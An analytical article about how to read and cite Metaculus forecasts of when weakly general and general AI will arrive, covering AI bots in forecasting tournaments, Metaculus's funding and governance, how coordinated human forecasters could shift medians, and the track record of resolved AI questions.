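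The choice of search tool seems to matter less. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average of 3.5 and the news service AskNews second with 3.2, but their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The number of sources may matter more. In the surveys, prize winners used an average of about 1.7 research sources and other developers 1.0, though more dedicated developers may have both added more sources and improved everything else.

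Most winners combined several forecasts for each question, corrected the result for systematic errors and set limits on how extreme it could be. Developers disagreed about whether it helped to extremise forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. One developer lost about $500 in prize money because of a bug that affected a rare type of question.

### AI entrants in the Metaculus Cup

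The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, including bots, though only people can win its prizes. Metaculus' simple bots have done moderately well in it. In spring 2026, one of them ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%, but most of the people it beat had hardly taken part. Only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among them too, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

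Specialised bots did better. In the same season, a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third behind two people. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs finished first, second and fifth on 5 September. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI took the top two places.

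A bot by Jeffrey Liang won. He estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Inc. Russia, the bot was called laertes, and a bot from the London company Mantic came second. Both bots had been in the team that narrowly lost to the Pros in the spring.

The summer bot tournament covered roughly the same months as the Cup, and there the Pros finished a fraction ahead. The two results are compatible because the contests differ in several ways:

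- **Opponents.** The Cup attracts good forecasters, but they aren't necessarily the best in the world. In FutureEval, the bots faced a team of ten Pros whose forecasts Metaculus had combined.
- **Updating.** Cup scores accumulate over each question's life, so entrants gain by updating whenever news arrives. A bot can do this for every question, day and night. FutureEval counts only the forecast standing at the close.
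- **Copying.** Cup entrants can see the Community Prediction after the hidden period and adjust their forecasts. FutureEval's bots never see the Pros' forecasts.
- **Luck.** The Cup has about 50 questions and ranks hundreds of individuals. A small lead in FutureEval is uncertain even with twice as many questions and two teams.

If 50 equally good forecasters competed seriously for the Cup and ten of them were bots, a bot would win by chance 20% of the time, and bots would take both of the top places about 4% of the time. The summer result is therefore reasonable evidence that the best bots were better than a typical serious entrant, but weaker evidence that they were better than the best people.

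Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likewise compares the Cup to an exhibition match. According to Metaculus, the next Cup runs until 1 January 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results broadly consistent with FutureEval's, finding that the leading models were probably level with elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

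### AI help behind human forecasts

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default, but people can still consult an AI and enter its answer as their own. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional helping him. Metaculus has made this easier with Autocast, a tool that forecasts almost any question a user enters. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Hanania trying it with the company's product director in December 2026.

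FutureEval's rule against a human in the loop limits the help people can give bots, but it doesn't restrict human forecasters' use of AI. Metaculus did not measure how much AI help the Pros had in spring 2026. If most of them used it, the tournament compared people working with AI against AI alone, and the Pros' tiny lead is even weaker evidence of what people can do unaided.

AI help could make individual forecasts better and still make the crowd less useful, because people who consult the same model will share its errors. If 100 forecasters each typically miss the true probability by 15 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by only 1.5. Now suppose that each error has a part of about 7.5 points that comes from the same AI model and a separate part of about 13 points. Each person is as accurate as before, since √(7.5² + 13²) is about 15, but the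 average now typically misses by

√(7.5² + 13²/100) = 7.6 points.

Adding more forecasters would hardly help, because averaging doesn't reduce the errors they share. The recency weights could make the problem worse, since people who use AI can update more often and so get more weight. Excluding bot accounts doesn't prevent either effect.

The tournaments also provide little evidence of AI's skill on questions that stay open for years, because the questions in FutureEval and the Cup resolve within months. Riviere thinks that people still forecast better over longer periods, although good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. Astral Codex Ten asked two specialised AIs about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%, but the author, who supports such a treaty, suspected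 that the question was too unlike those they had been tested on. The same doubt applies to AI forecasts of the date of general AI, because no AI has a track record on questions like that. If a person copies an AI's date into question 3479, the Community Prediction counts it as a human forecast.

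## Who founded, funds and controls Metaculus

Metaculus approves the questions on its site, calculates the headline forecasts and decides how questions resolve. Anyone who relies on its forecasts of when general AI will arrive therefore has reason to ask who runs the company, who funds it, and whether any of them would prefer a particular forecast.

### Founders, chief executives and owners

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist, launched Metaculus with Max Wainwright in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

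Gaia Dempsey became chief executive after advising the company and leading its pandemic work. One of the founders, apparently Aguirre, announced her appointment in a Metaculus post. He said he would stay on as president of the board and that the other founders would remain closely involved.

Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024 and still held the post in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed a platform to help under-resourced communities communicate with government officials. Before that, he founded a company that forecast public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers. According to Hanania, the company's director of product at Metaculus is Sylvain Chevalier, who explained much of the scoring system to users.

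In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation. Such a company can have shareholders and make profits, but its directors must also consider a public purpose written into its charter. The charter commits Metaculus to helping forecasters and forecasting researchers develop, informing the decisions of people who serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts. These commitments don't require the company to be independent of its founders or funders. In most American states, members of the public can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

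Metaculus's About page has sections for its team, board and advisers, but none for its shareholders. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. Readers therefore can't look up who has the power to replace the directors.

### Eleven million dollars from one funder

Metaculus's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy lists five awards to Metaculus, totaling $11,882,400.

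| Award date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and its services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |
| 2024 or later | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

The funder cited AI among its reasons for the grants. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* describes the 2022 grant as a way to get better planning tools for priorities such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* state that the next two grants aimed to make forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemics more accurate, to help people working on them make better decisions.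 The money for comparing language models with people came from the funder's programme on AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*.

These pages are good evidence of what the funder wanted, but they aren't independent assessments of Metaculus. For example, Open Philanthropy let Metaculus staff review the page about the 2019 contract before publishing it.

About 95% of the money was for the platform as a whole. A general grant gives the funder less control over individual questions than a commission does, because it pays for staff and software that every question uses. But it can make the company more dependent on the funder. Metaculus received three large grants from the same funder, about a year apart, so it had a regular reason to keep that funder satisfied.

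In a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Metaculus may now have a better chance of getting another large grant from Coefficient Giving for a project about AI than for general improvements to the site.

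### Income from paid services

Metaculus also sells services. In autumn 2026, it offered to run tournaments, provide Pro Forecasters, and set up private instances, which are separate forecasting spaces for a single organisation. Its partners have included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the charity evaluator GiveWell, Bridgewater and the research organisation RAND. In October 2025, it was recruiting for consulting roles.

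Paid work could make Metaculus less dependent on grants, but the two sources overlap. Metaculus invites non-profits to apply for grants with it, so a foundation may pay for a project that a partner commissions. The prize pools don't show how much Metaculus earns, because the money goes to forecasters. Private American companies don't normally have to publish their accounts, so outsiders can't tell from the list of partners how long Metaculus could operate without grants.

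### Publishing the code

Turan (2024) announced on 5 June that Metaculus would make its software open source in the third quarter of the year. Turan argued that a forecasting service for the public benefit needs the trust of its forecasters, and that outside programmers would bring new ideas and extra capacity. Metaculus rewrote the whole platform, partly to make it easier for these programmers to build on the code, and released the rewritten site on 7 October, a week after the quarter ended.

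Staff had discussed this before Turan joined, but they worried about security and about how hard the code would be for outsiders to use. They also feared that some forecasters would find ways to game the system. For example, if a bug gave extra points to anyone who withdrew and re-entered a forecast at the right moment, a forecaster who found it in the code could quietly use it to win prizes.

Turan thought the benefits outweighed this risk because the new scoring system had run for some time without problems. This was only modest reassurance, since the scores were about seven months old and nobody outside the company had been able to read the code. But open code also lets honest users find a bug before someone exploits it.

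Metaculus pays between $200 and $2,000 for a report of a security flaw, depending on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and they get nothing if they make it public. Metaculus's examples involve leaked personal data and control of the site, so it isn't clear that a scoring loophole would qualify.

One reader of Turan's announcement, whose organisation also publishes its code, doubted that many people would run their own version of Metaculus, because the software was probably too large and interconnected. By February 2025, Metaculus reported that a dozen organisations had copied the code and that a third of the people contributing to it came from outside the company. Organisations that copied the code may not be running their own versions, but the outside contributors are a clear benefit.

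### What outsiders can and can't check

Anyone can now read the code and run the site on their own computer, using a sample database from Metaculus. This lets people check the software behind the Community Prediction as well as the formula in the FAQ. They couldn't do this for the old Metaculus Prediction because its algorithm was proprietary.

Publishing the code doesn't prove that the live site runs the same version. To check the Community Prediction on a question independently, an outsider would need to know which forecasts were still active, when people made them, and which ones came from the same person. Hassoun and colleagues didn't know which forecasts came from the same person, so they couldn't have reproduced the figure exactly.

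Turan also said that Metaculus might keep some products for businesses proprietary, but he did not list them.

Permission to use Metaculus's code doesn't include permission to republish everything people have entered on the site. Metaculus has an API that lets other programs retrieve questions and submit forecasts, and Turan invited researchers to test new ways of combining forecasts on the site's data. But someone who wants to build a product from the forecasts needs to check the API's conditions and the terms of use first.

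### Influence on topics and participants

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk goes back to the start of its support for Metaculus. When it set up a dedicated forecasting programme, it said that its AI governance team had previously been responsible for forecasting grants. Javier Prieto, who reviewed the 2020 AI tournament for Open Philanthropy, moved from that team to the new programme.

Metaculus has also made AI a priority in its hiring. It advertised for someone to develop a full programme of AI forecasting and recruited a team to forecast "an enormous set of questions" about AI. Grants may have encouraged this, but so may the founders' interests and demand from readers. A forecasting site with no connection to these funders would probably also cover AI heavily, given how important the subject has become.

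The company's announcements cover a broader range of subjects. Metaculus' *News* has 30 posts from February to October 2025, and 11 of their titles are about AI. Eight of those 11 are about bots and how well they forecast, and three are about AI's wider effects or future. Other posts cover financial markets, American democracy and government research budgets. This is evidence that Metaculus works on subjects other than AI, although a count of announcements doesn't show how much staff time or money each subject gets.

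Participants also have links to the funder and to effective altruism, a movement that includes many of the people most worried about AI. Metaculus lists a Pro Forecaster who used to work on global catastrophic risks as a research fellow at Coefficient Giving. That experience may make her better informed about AI, but if many people on a panel share the same background, they could make the same mistakes.

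Metaculus (2025) reported that forecasters had donated $21,966 of their winnings to funds and charities aligned with effective altruism since the start of 2023. This is limited evidence of forecasters' ties to effective altruism, because Metaculus forwards donations only to organisations on its own list and the total is small compared with the $175,000 that the bot tournaments alone offer each year. Most of the ten leading recipients work on global poverty or animal welfare, not AI.

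Large contests bring in many people from elsewhere. More than 17,000 people from over 100 countries registered for the 2025 Bridgewater contest. But people who join to forecast economic news won't necessarily answer questions about general AI, and those who do may already follow the subject closely. If people who worry about AI also tend to expect general AI sooner, the Community Prediction could be too early even if everyone forecasts honestly.

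Participants' benchmark forecasts in the 2020 AI tournament were too low. If they had been eager to believe that AI was advancing quickly, their forecasts should have been too high. This is limited evidence about whether forecasters exaggerate progress, because none of those questions was about the date of general AI and different people forecast on Metaculus now.

### Influence on forecasts and resolutions

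A founder or funder who wanted to move a headline forecast could do so without changing the code, by encouraging people who share their views to join. Chevalier wrote in *Predictions as Public Works Project* that forecasts should be "robust to manipulation", but the recency weights make a coordinated group surprisingly powerful.

Suppose 1,700 people have standing forecasts on question 3479, about weakly general AI, and 30 new people join on the same day. The formula gives the newcomers about 31% of the weight. If they put almost all their probability after 2029, and Metaculus averages the curves in the usual way, the community curve F becomes

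F(t) = 0.69 × G(t) + 0.31 × H(t),

where G is the existing curve and H, the newcomers' curve, is close to zero before 2030. The median is where F reaches 50%, so G must reach 0.5/0.69, or about 72%. In October 2026, the community's median was September 2027 and its upper quartile was November 2029. Thirty people could therefore have delayed the headline date by nearly two years, to around the middle of 2029. An equally determined group could have pulled it earlier.

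There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and the effect would fade as other people forecast or updated. A sudden jump would also be visible on the graph. But an organisation could accidentally have a similar effect by sending its members a link. Other forecasters have little reason to correct the error because so few points are at stake on this question.

Question resolution is better protected from funders because only Metaculus administrators can enter an answer. But they work for the company, so this doesn't protect questions from its own interests. Written criteria and public objections give more protection, because users can compare a decision with the criteria and challenge it.

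Only some of those interests favour announcing AGI early. Someone who wants governments to act on AI might welcome a declaration that weakly general AI has arrived. But Metaculus gets publicity every time a journalist quotes question 3479, and that would largely stop once the question resolved. The question was still open in October 2026, but this is only weak evidence against a rush to resolve it, since no system had clearly passed every test.

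Aguirre has the clearest conflict of interest. He helped found both Metaculus and an institute that campaigns on AI, and he wrote question 3479, whose original terms let him vote on any dispute and choose the two other judges. This doesn't mean he would decide dishonestly. The question has fixed tests, which he chose in January 2020, more than three years before his institute called for a pause in AI training. But a borderline decision would look much more trustworthy if he chose judges with no ties to Metaculus, the institute or an AI company and published their reasons, which he could do without changing the question's terms.

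## Reading and citing a Metaculus forecast about AI

In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that Metaculus expected "human-like AI" in early 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had a year before. The forecast was for question 3479, which requires an AI system to pass four tests, not to be like a human in general. The article gave the previous year's median as October 2042, so the forecast had moved by about 17 years. The 25-year figure was roughly the change since early 2020. Readers can avoid mistakes like these by checking a few details on the question page.

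### Six checks, applied to question 3479

A clear citation starts with the question's number and full title, because Metaculus has several questions with similar names. Question 3479 is about the first weakly general AI system, and question 5121 is about the first general one. "The Metaculus date for AGI" could mean the median forecast for either, and in October 2026 those medians were more than three years apart.

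The next step is to read the resolution criteria. Question 3479 requires one system to pass a Turing test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on SAT mathematics and explore an Atari game. The question resolves to the date of a public announcement, but Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that such a system might exist before the public knows about it.

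A citation should also give the date on which the page displayed the forecast. A stored copy of a web page can show a forecast that is older than the copy. One copy of the Metaculus page, stored in November 2025, has a median of 21 October 2027, but that forecast is almost certainly at least eleven months older than the copy. The copy counts only 1,523 forecasters, and the question already had 1,554 in December 2024. A copy from 30 October 2025 has a similar median, 17 October 2027, but this is a coincidence. The 30 October copy is more trustworthy because it lists news stories from the previous day.

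A forecast is best cited with its quartiles as well as its median. On 26 October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, and the quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a median of 2036 and quartiles of 2029 and 2059. At that time, the community gave about a 10% chance to a date within the next few years and another 10% to one more than a century away. The range between the quartiles has since shrunk from thirty years to about three.

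The number of recent forecasters is harder to find. The page displays a total of about 1,800, but about 55 people can hold half the weight in a crowd of that size. Readers can at least count new forecasters by comparing dated copies of the page. The total rose by 109 between 21 December 2024 and 18 July 2025, to 1,663, and by only 11 over the next six weeks. These figures leave out people who updated an existing forecast, so they don't show how many forecasts are current.

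The label "Include Bots" is also worth checking for. Metaculus leaves bots out by default, so the October 2026 figure should be a forecast by people, some of whom may have consulted an AI. If it included bots, readers couldn't fairly compare it with earlier medians, though it wouldn't necessarily be worse. According to Telling the Future, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026.

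### The medians since 2020

The table includes only readings with secure dates. Quartiles are in brackets.

| Date of reading | Question 3479, weakly general AI | Question 5121, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| November 2020 | 2032 | — |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 (2029 – 2059) | — |
| October 2021 | 2047 | — |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | — |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | — |
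| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | — | July 2043 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | — |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| March to July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 21 December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | — |
| February 2025 | — | mid-2030 (2026 – 2039) |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | — |
| 9 August 2025 | — | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) |
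| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | — |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| 26 February 2026 | — | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | — |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | — |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

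Most of the readings before 2024 come from people who wrote down the figure at the time. The Decoder's article is undated, but it discusses GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted it on 18 July. Most of the later readings come from stored copies of Metaculus pages, such as one showing July 2032 for question 5121. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the reading from February 2026.

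The exact day a forecast is read can matter. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) recorded a median of November 2032 for question 3479 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April 2022. The median was June 2032 by 4:42 p.m. and February 2032 the next morning, so accurate quotations taken within a day of each other could differ by nine months.

### Why the medians moved

Forecasters don't have to explain why they change their forecasts, so most explanations for a change in the median are guesses. Metaculus lets users suggest and vote on "key factors", but these don't help much. In October 2025, the top factor on question 3479 was a war between China and Taiwan, with 27 votes for an earlier date. An AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes, and reliable AI agents with published evaluations had one.

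The sharp drop in April 2022 is the best documented. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported that the median had fallen to 2033 after about a year in the 2040s. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, suggested that the drop was caused by the recent release of the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a study of how to scale up models. He also mentioned a very pessimistic post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it.

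The timing fits these explanations, but the number of forecasters also jumped. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a commenter noted that about 60 people had joined within a few days. Over the month, the total rose from 284 to 354. Under the recency formula, those 70 newcomers would have held about 87% of the weight if no existing forecaster had updated. Some surely did, but the median could have fallen by years even if none of them had changed their mind. The commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new research or were following the crowd.

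The reason for the rise before that drop is even less clear. One commenter wondered whether people had pushed their dates back because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. In the discussion of Chris_Leong's post, the writer gwern noticed that the forecasts for question 5121 had drifted later through 2021 and seemed to reverse in December, before the results that people usually credit for the drop. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to show which month the change began.

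A median can also move later just because time passes. At the end of August 2025, the community gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would appear before 9 January 2026. Suppose that day arrived without one and forecasters had learned nothing else. They should remove the 25% and scale up the rest. If a share a of the old probability has expired, the new median is the date at which the old curve reached

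(1 + a)/2.

Here, that is 62.5%, which the forecast probably reaches some time in 2028. The median would therefore move at least a year later even without bad news about AI. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, so the passage of time could explain the whole delay if forecasters were confident that nobody had already announced a qualifying system.

Between July and October 2026, the median moved from August 2028 to September 2027. The passage of time can't explain this, because it never makes the median earlier on its own. Forecasters must have changed their minds, or people with different views joined. Rapid progress in AI is a likely reason. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI reached 94% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by September 2026. But the timing is the only evidence that this kind of news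 moved the median.

### Why the two questions are years apart

Question 5121 has a later median mainly because its tests are harder. They include assembling a model car and solving a large set of programming problems. Longterm Wiki's summary of a February 2025 analysis describes AI as closest to passing the language tests and further behind in robotics and coding.

Some readers have still found the gap suspicious. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one was puzzled by an 11-year gap when Metaculus expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. In 2023, a commenter on Chris_Leong's post similarly objected that the two medians were about eight years apart, but Metaculus forecasters expected only 42.6 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, which should be at least as capable as general AI.

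The problem remained in October 2026. The medians for questions 3479 and 5121 were 38 months apart, while the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months. This looks like a contradiction, but the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference. Here are three invented futures, each equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years between them |
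|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| B | 2028 | 2036 | 8 |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 |
| Median | 2028 | 2036 | 1 |

The median dates are eight years apart, although the median forecast for the gap is one year. The superintelligence question also had only 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for question 5121. The forecasts may well be inconsistent, but subtracting one median from another cannot establish that.

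### Common mistakes

In October 2026, a headline such as "1,800 forecasters expect AGI in September 2027" would have been wrong in several ways. The question was about weakly general AI, and many of the 1,800 forecasts were old. People who expect 2026 and people who expect 2032 can also both contribute to a median in 2027, so the median doesn't show that forecasters agree on a date. The chance of an announcement in September 2027 was probably only 1% or 2%, judging from the quartiles.

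People also compare forecasts that use different definitions. The Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes an investor's report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. It also cites a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) whose median forecast was 2050. For that panel, AGI has to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system could pass the four tests in question 3479 and still fall far short of this standard. The 23 years between 2027 and 2050 therefore don't measure how much the panel disagrees with Metaculus.

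Adding up the probabilities in a question group can give a meaningless total. Suppose a group has forecasts of 20%, 35% and 45% that an AI will win a contest before 2028, 2029 and 2030. These add up to 100%, but a win isn't certain, because each period includes the earlier ones. The chance of a win before 2030 is 45%, and the chance of a first win during 2029 is 10% (45% minus 35%).

Combining forecasts from separate questions can be just as misleading. In October 2026, Metaculus displayed an 87% chance that the developers of the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that they would be part of a government project. These figures don't imply a 2% chance for everyone else, because a company could be working on a government project and different people answered the two questions.

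The forecast on another page was a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. It includes extinction from causes other than AI and leaves out anything that happens before AGI or more than five years after it, so it isn't a forecast of the total risk from AI. Forecasters who predicted extinction could never collect points for being right, so the scoring gives them little reason to take the possibility seriously.

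Extrapolating a trend from past medians is also unreliable. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post found that the median for question 5121 had been moving earlier by about 5.5 years per year. The commenter extended the trend until the predicted arrival of AGI fell on the same day as the forecast, which gave 9 October 2025, or 31 October 2023 using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. Both dates passed while the question was still open. If forecasters could predict such a trend, they should have moved their forecasts all the way at once.

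### Who chooses to forecast on AGI

People choose whether to forecast on AGI, so those who do aren't a representative sample. In 2022, Alexander described his own community as insular, and another commenter noted that a date for AGI can signal which group someone belongs to. A sceptic who considers the subject silly has little reason to forecast. In August 2025, the community curve for question 3479 had only 2.3% of its probability after 2200, so people who think such a system will never exist were either rare or had very little weight.

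This could make the median too early, but interest in AI may also make people better informed. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened since. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. A more representative crowd might therefore have done worse on these questions. But Todd had his own forecasts to defend, and he wasn't studying the people on Metaculus.

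The size of the selection effect is unknown. Metaculus could estimate it by inviting a random sample of forecasters who normally answer other questions to forecast on question 3479, and comparing their median with the question's existing median. Paying them would help include people who wouldn't otherwise answer it.

### What resolved AI questions show

Metaculus's own analysis of yes-or-no AI questions gave the Community Prediction an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about the same score from giving 71% to one answer on every question. The old Metaculus Prediction did better, with 0.182, which corresponds to about 76%. Metaculus has since dropped that algorithm, so the algorithm's record doesn't support the forecasts that people quote today.

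A separate recalculation broke the scores down by how long before resolution the forecast was standing.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| One month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Six months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| One year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
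| Three years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, but this result comes from only 13 questions. If one event forecast at 20% had turned out differently, the average would have changed by (0.64 − 0.04)/13, or about 0.05. The rows also cover different questions, because a question that lasted three months has no forecast from a year before. The table suggests that the community was less accurate on AI than on other subjects, but it doesn't show that its AI forecasts are useless.

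More recent evidence also suggests that forecasters expected too little progress, as Prieto found with the benchmarks in the 2020 tournament. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people on the same panel expected, but the score was nearly three times that by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. They were closer on the wider economy. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output.

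One Metaculus forecast may contain the same error. In 2025, 181 forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for when an AI program would be better than humans at forecasting on the site. A bot won the Metaculus Cup the following summer. The win may not meet the question's criteria, but it makes 2030 look late.

For question 3479, by contrast, the community's 2023 forecast has so far proved too early. It gave an even chance that a qualifying system would be public by January 2026, but the question was still open in October 2026. This is weak evidence of bias, since even with perfectly calibrated forecasters, half of events should happen after the median date. The medians from other months add little, because they are all forecasts of the same event.

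### Why short questions can't validate an AGI forecast

Forecasters who accurately predicted hundreds of benchmark results on short-term questions would deserve more trust on AI in general. But they could still be badly wrong about AGI, because small errors about the speed of progress grow over time. If progress is 25% slower than they think, a milestone they expect in three months will arrive one month late, and one they expect in eight years will arrive 32 months late.

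Short-term questions also leave out the hardest part of forecasting AGI, which is judging which abilities are still missing and whether current methods can produce them. A question about next quarter's benchmark score usually requires neither judgment. Skill at one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

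Questions that run for many years would be a better test, but few have resolved. In the recalculation, only eight questions on any subject had a forecast from five years before resolution. The Community Prediction's average Brier score on those was 0.278, worse than always forecasting 50%, though eight questions are far too few to show that long-term forecasts generally fail. A commenter on the gap between the two AGI questions concluded that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no precedent. That is a reason to treat the AGI dates as informed opinion with an unknown error, whatever the site's record on shorter questions.

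### A model citation

A full citation of question 3479 could read:

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus Community Prediction for question 3479, "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", had a median of 3 September 2027. Its 25th percentile was 23 September 2026 and its 75th percentile was 1 November 2029. To qualify, a single AI system must pass a Turing test, a common-sense test and an SAT mathematics test, and explore an Atari game. About 1,800 people have forecast on the question since January 2020. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default.

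A journalist with room for only one sentence could write:

> In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance that a single AI system would pass a set of four tests by September 2027, and a one-in-four chance that none would do so until after October 2029.
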